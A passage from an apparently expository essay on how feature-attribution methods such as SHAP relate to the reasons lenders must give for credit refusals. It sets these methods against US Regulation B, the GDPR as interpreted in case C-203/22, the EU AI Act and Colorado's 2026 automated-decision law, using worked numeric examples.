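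The limits of SHAP therefore also apply to the commentary's own methods, which don't require machine learning. Suppose two lenders each give an applicant 6 points less than average for having four credit cards. One lender gives more points to people with more cards, and the other gives more points to people with fewer. Both can write only "number of credit cards" on the notice. The applicant would have to open another account to gain points with the first lender and close one to gain points with the second, but she can't tell which from either notice. The guessing theorem extends this problem to every complete and linear attribution.

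Machine-learning models raise a further difficulty, because a factor in a model with interactions has no points of its own. The score $x_1\cdot x_2^2$ from the first section is an example, with $x_1$ as savings and $x_2$ as payment history. We now compare a refused applicant at $(0,0)$ with a just-approved group at $(1,1)$. The Shapley value is $(-1/2,\,-1/2)$, so the two features tie. Integrated Gradients gives $(-1/3,\,-2/3)$, which makes payment history the main reason. Occlusion gives $(0,0)$, because raising either feature alone leaves the score at zero, so it supplies none of the reasons that the lender's notice must include.

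The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. One can check this for a scorecard, but a model with interactions has no factor points to check against. One sensible reading is that a method should at least reproduce one of the two comparisons when the lender applies it to an additive score. Marginal SHAP does so with the right baseline. The gradient doesn't, because it doesn't compare the applicant with anyone else.

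### Only factors that the lender scored

The commentary does more to settle the dispute about how to remove a feature. If a lender refuses credit based on a credit scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate only to factors the system actually scores. Conditional removal can break this rule, because a lender using it could name a factor that the system didn't use, such as body mass index in the study by Chen and colleagues. The rule in effect makes the dummy property, one axiom among several in the theory, a legal requirement here.

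The same rule creates problems for the proposal that only features associated with the target should count as important. A suppressor feature may have no association with repayment on its own, yet the model scores it and an applicant can lose points on it, much as with the age of the car.

Sometimes no attribution of the score is an appropriate source of reasons for a refusal. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it has to give the bankruptcy as the reason. If an applicant's score is high enough but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the officer looked at factors that the score also uses. The lender therefore first has to establish which step produced the refusal.

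### What would change the outcome

The refused applicant at $(3,4)$ needs 7 more points. If the lender gives job length as the main reason and she reaches the average applicant's 6 years, she has $12+12=24$ points. If it gives savings and she reaches the just-approved average of 6 thousand, she has $6+18=24$. In both cases she has made up the shortfall on the main reason, but the lender refuses her again because she is still one point short.

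She would pass with 6.5 years in the job, with about 6.33 thousand in savings, or with two more years in the job and one thousand more in savings. She can't work this out from the shortfalls unless she also knows the weights and the passing score.

European law comes closer to requiring this kind of information. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after a mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract based on an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The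 Court added that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

That last suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, or a short table of them. For the applicant above, the lender could write that she would have passed with 6.5 years in the job or with 6.33 thousand in savings, other things unchanged. A list of SHAP values doesn't contain this information. The Court didn't make counterfactuals compulsory, so a European lender might satisfy the GDPR in another way. But it can't assume that a notice written for Regulation B will also satisfy the GDPR.

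Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from whoever used the AI system. The right covers high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The explanation must clearly describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't specify whether a "main element" is a large attribution, a necessary feature or something else. The right was due to start on August 2, 2026, under the Act's original timetable, which the EU's Omnibus amendments later changed for high-risk systems.

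### Corrections and human review in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) lets refused applicants act on the reasons they receive. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported that the governor signed it on May 14, 2026, replacing the state's 2024 AI Act before that act took effect. A company has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the decision and the part that automated technology played in it. The consumer can then ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. A lender's ECOA notice counts towards these duties if it also contains what Colorado requires.

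The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In October 2026, enforcement still depended on pending litigation involving the AI company xAI, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). By December 2, the state's Department of Law had adopted the detailed rules. They also cover loan servicing and debt collection, so they apply to decisions about existing accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

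The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), resembled Regulation B in asking for the principal reasons "with specificity". Its example of a sufficient answer, "credit score and length of employment", included no comparison and no direction of effect. The draft went further than Regulation B when a principal reason was a score or an inference about the person. The company then had to identify the personal data behind it and, for a score, disclose the number. A lender therefore wouldn't be able to cite only an intermediate feature such as "risk score" when that feature is the output of another model. A company that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons wouldn't comply, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act*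 (2026).

An applicant who has the right to correct her data can't learn from an attribution whether an error changed the decision. Suppose the lender recorded her savings as 4 thousand by mistake. If the true figure is 6 thousand, her corrected score is 24 and she still fails, but if it is 7 thousand, her score is 27 and she passes. The original notice would be the same in both cases. Someone has to run the model on the corrected record to find out whether the error mattered. The Colorado General Assembly requires human reviewers to have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but its definition of a meaningful review doesn't mention rerunning the model. A reviewer who has only the attributions can't tell whether the error mattered either.

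### Matching the question to the method

People who ask for reasons may have at least three questions in mind, and the laws above emphasise different ones.

| Question | What answers it | Main difficulty | Closest legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did she fall short of others? | Point shortfalls, or marginal SHAP with those others as the baseline | The answer depends on the comparison group | Regulation B's commentary on credit scores |
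| What would change the outcome? | Counterfactual explanations, or running the model on altered inputs | Near neighbours can get opposite advice, and the change may be out of reach | GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 |
| Which inputs did the decision depend on? | Minimal sufficient sets and contrastive sets | There may be too many to list | Regulation B's commentary on automatic denials |

The argument about American notices can be set out in three premises:

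1. Regulation B requires the principal reasons and an accurate description of the factors scored. It doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted.
2. The CFPB allows lenders to select reasons by comparing the applicant with either of two groups.
3. The two comparisons can produce different main reasons, and neither shows what a change in one factor would do.

The first two premises imply that a lender can lawfully base its notices on attributions. The theorems don't change this. They limit what an applicant can infer from an attribution about the effects of changing a feature, and Regulation B doesn't require notices to support that inference.

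By the third premise, acting on a listed reason need not lead to approval, so a lender that implies it would can mislead the applicant. "Savings" is an accurate reason for the applicant at $(3,4)$, but "you would have been approved with savings of 6 thousand" is false. Before giving such advice, the lender should run the model with the proposed change.

The third premise also supports stating which comparison the lender used, although Regulation B doesn't require this. An applicant who reads only "savings" can't know whether another permitted comparison would have put a different factor first. The lender could tell her what it measured by writing "compared with people we narrowly approved, you lost the most points on savings".

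The first premise is the weakest one for models with interactions. The regulation doesn't define "principal", and a court could decide that a reason is principal only if the lender would have approved the applicant without it. Many attributions wouldn't meet that standard. The commentary's own comparisons wouldn't meet it either, because the applicant at $(3,4)$ would have failed even with an average score on either factor. Such a ruling therefore seems unlikely.

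### Would a retrained model give other reasons?

Caraker and colleagues argue that correlated features make adverse action notices arbitrary. In their example, a credit model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, whose correlation typically has an absolute value of 0.7 to 0.85. If the model is retrained 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. They conclude that a report naming income as the primary adverse factor is "a coin flip".

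Their theorem concerns rankings over a whole dataset, whereas a notice gives reasons to one person. With the two linear models from the section on retraining, whether the main reason changes depends on the applicant. One model weights two features at 1.2 and 0.8, and the other reverses the weights. An applicant who is 1 unit below average on both features has the same score under both models, but her main reason changes from the first feature to the second. For someone 2 units below average on the first feature and 0.5 below on the second, the shortfalls are 2.4 and 0.4 under one model and 1.6 and 0.6 under the other, so the first feature is the main reason under both.

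The main reason changes only if the larger shortfall is at most one and a half times the smaller, measured in the features' own units. If the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, this is true of about 43% of the applicants who are below average on both. Most of these applicants would see both features anyway on a notice that lists four reasons.

The notice is still accurate when this happens. The law concerns the factors that the lender used to score this applicant, and other models it might have trained had no part in that decision. But the change of reasons matters to someone who reapplies after the lender has retrained its model, because she may have spent a year working on a factor that has since become less important.

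Averaging attributions over many retrained models, as Caraker and colleagues recommend for rankings, would make the reasons more stable, but they would describe models that didn't make the decision. A lender can avoid this by scoring applicants with the models' average score. SHAP is linear in the model, so the averaged SHAP values are then the correct ones for the score the lender used. The averaging must keep the signs of the values, since a notice should list only factors that counted against the applicant.

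### Is a reasonable, consistent method enough?

A lender could reply that the law requires only a reasonable method, applied consistently, and that the rest is a matter for researchers. The commentary strongly supports this reply. The CFPB requires no particular method, endorses two that can produce different results, and accepts others whose results are similar. A lender that chooses one of those two methods, documents it and uses it for everyone has done what the agency describes. Short, standard reasons are also easier to read and check than a page of counterfactuals.

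This is mostly right as an account of what makes a notice lawful, but consistency alone isn't enough. A lender could use conditional SHAP for every notice and consistently name factors that its model never scored. A lender could also choose a method because it is convenient, then apply it consistently. In the example with five factors, a lender that would rather not discuss job length can use the just-approved comparison for all its notices and stop at four reasons. The applicant would have no sign that anything was missing. Naming the comparison would at least make the choice visible, and since four reasons is only the CFPB's suggestion, the lender could also list the fifth.
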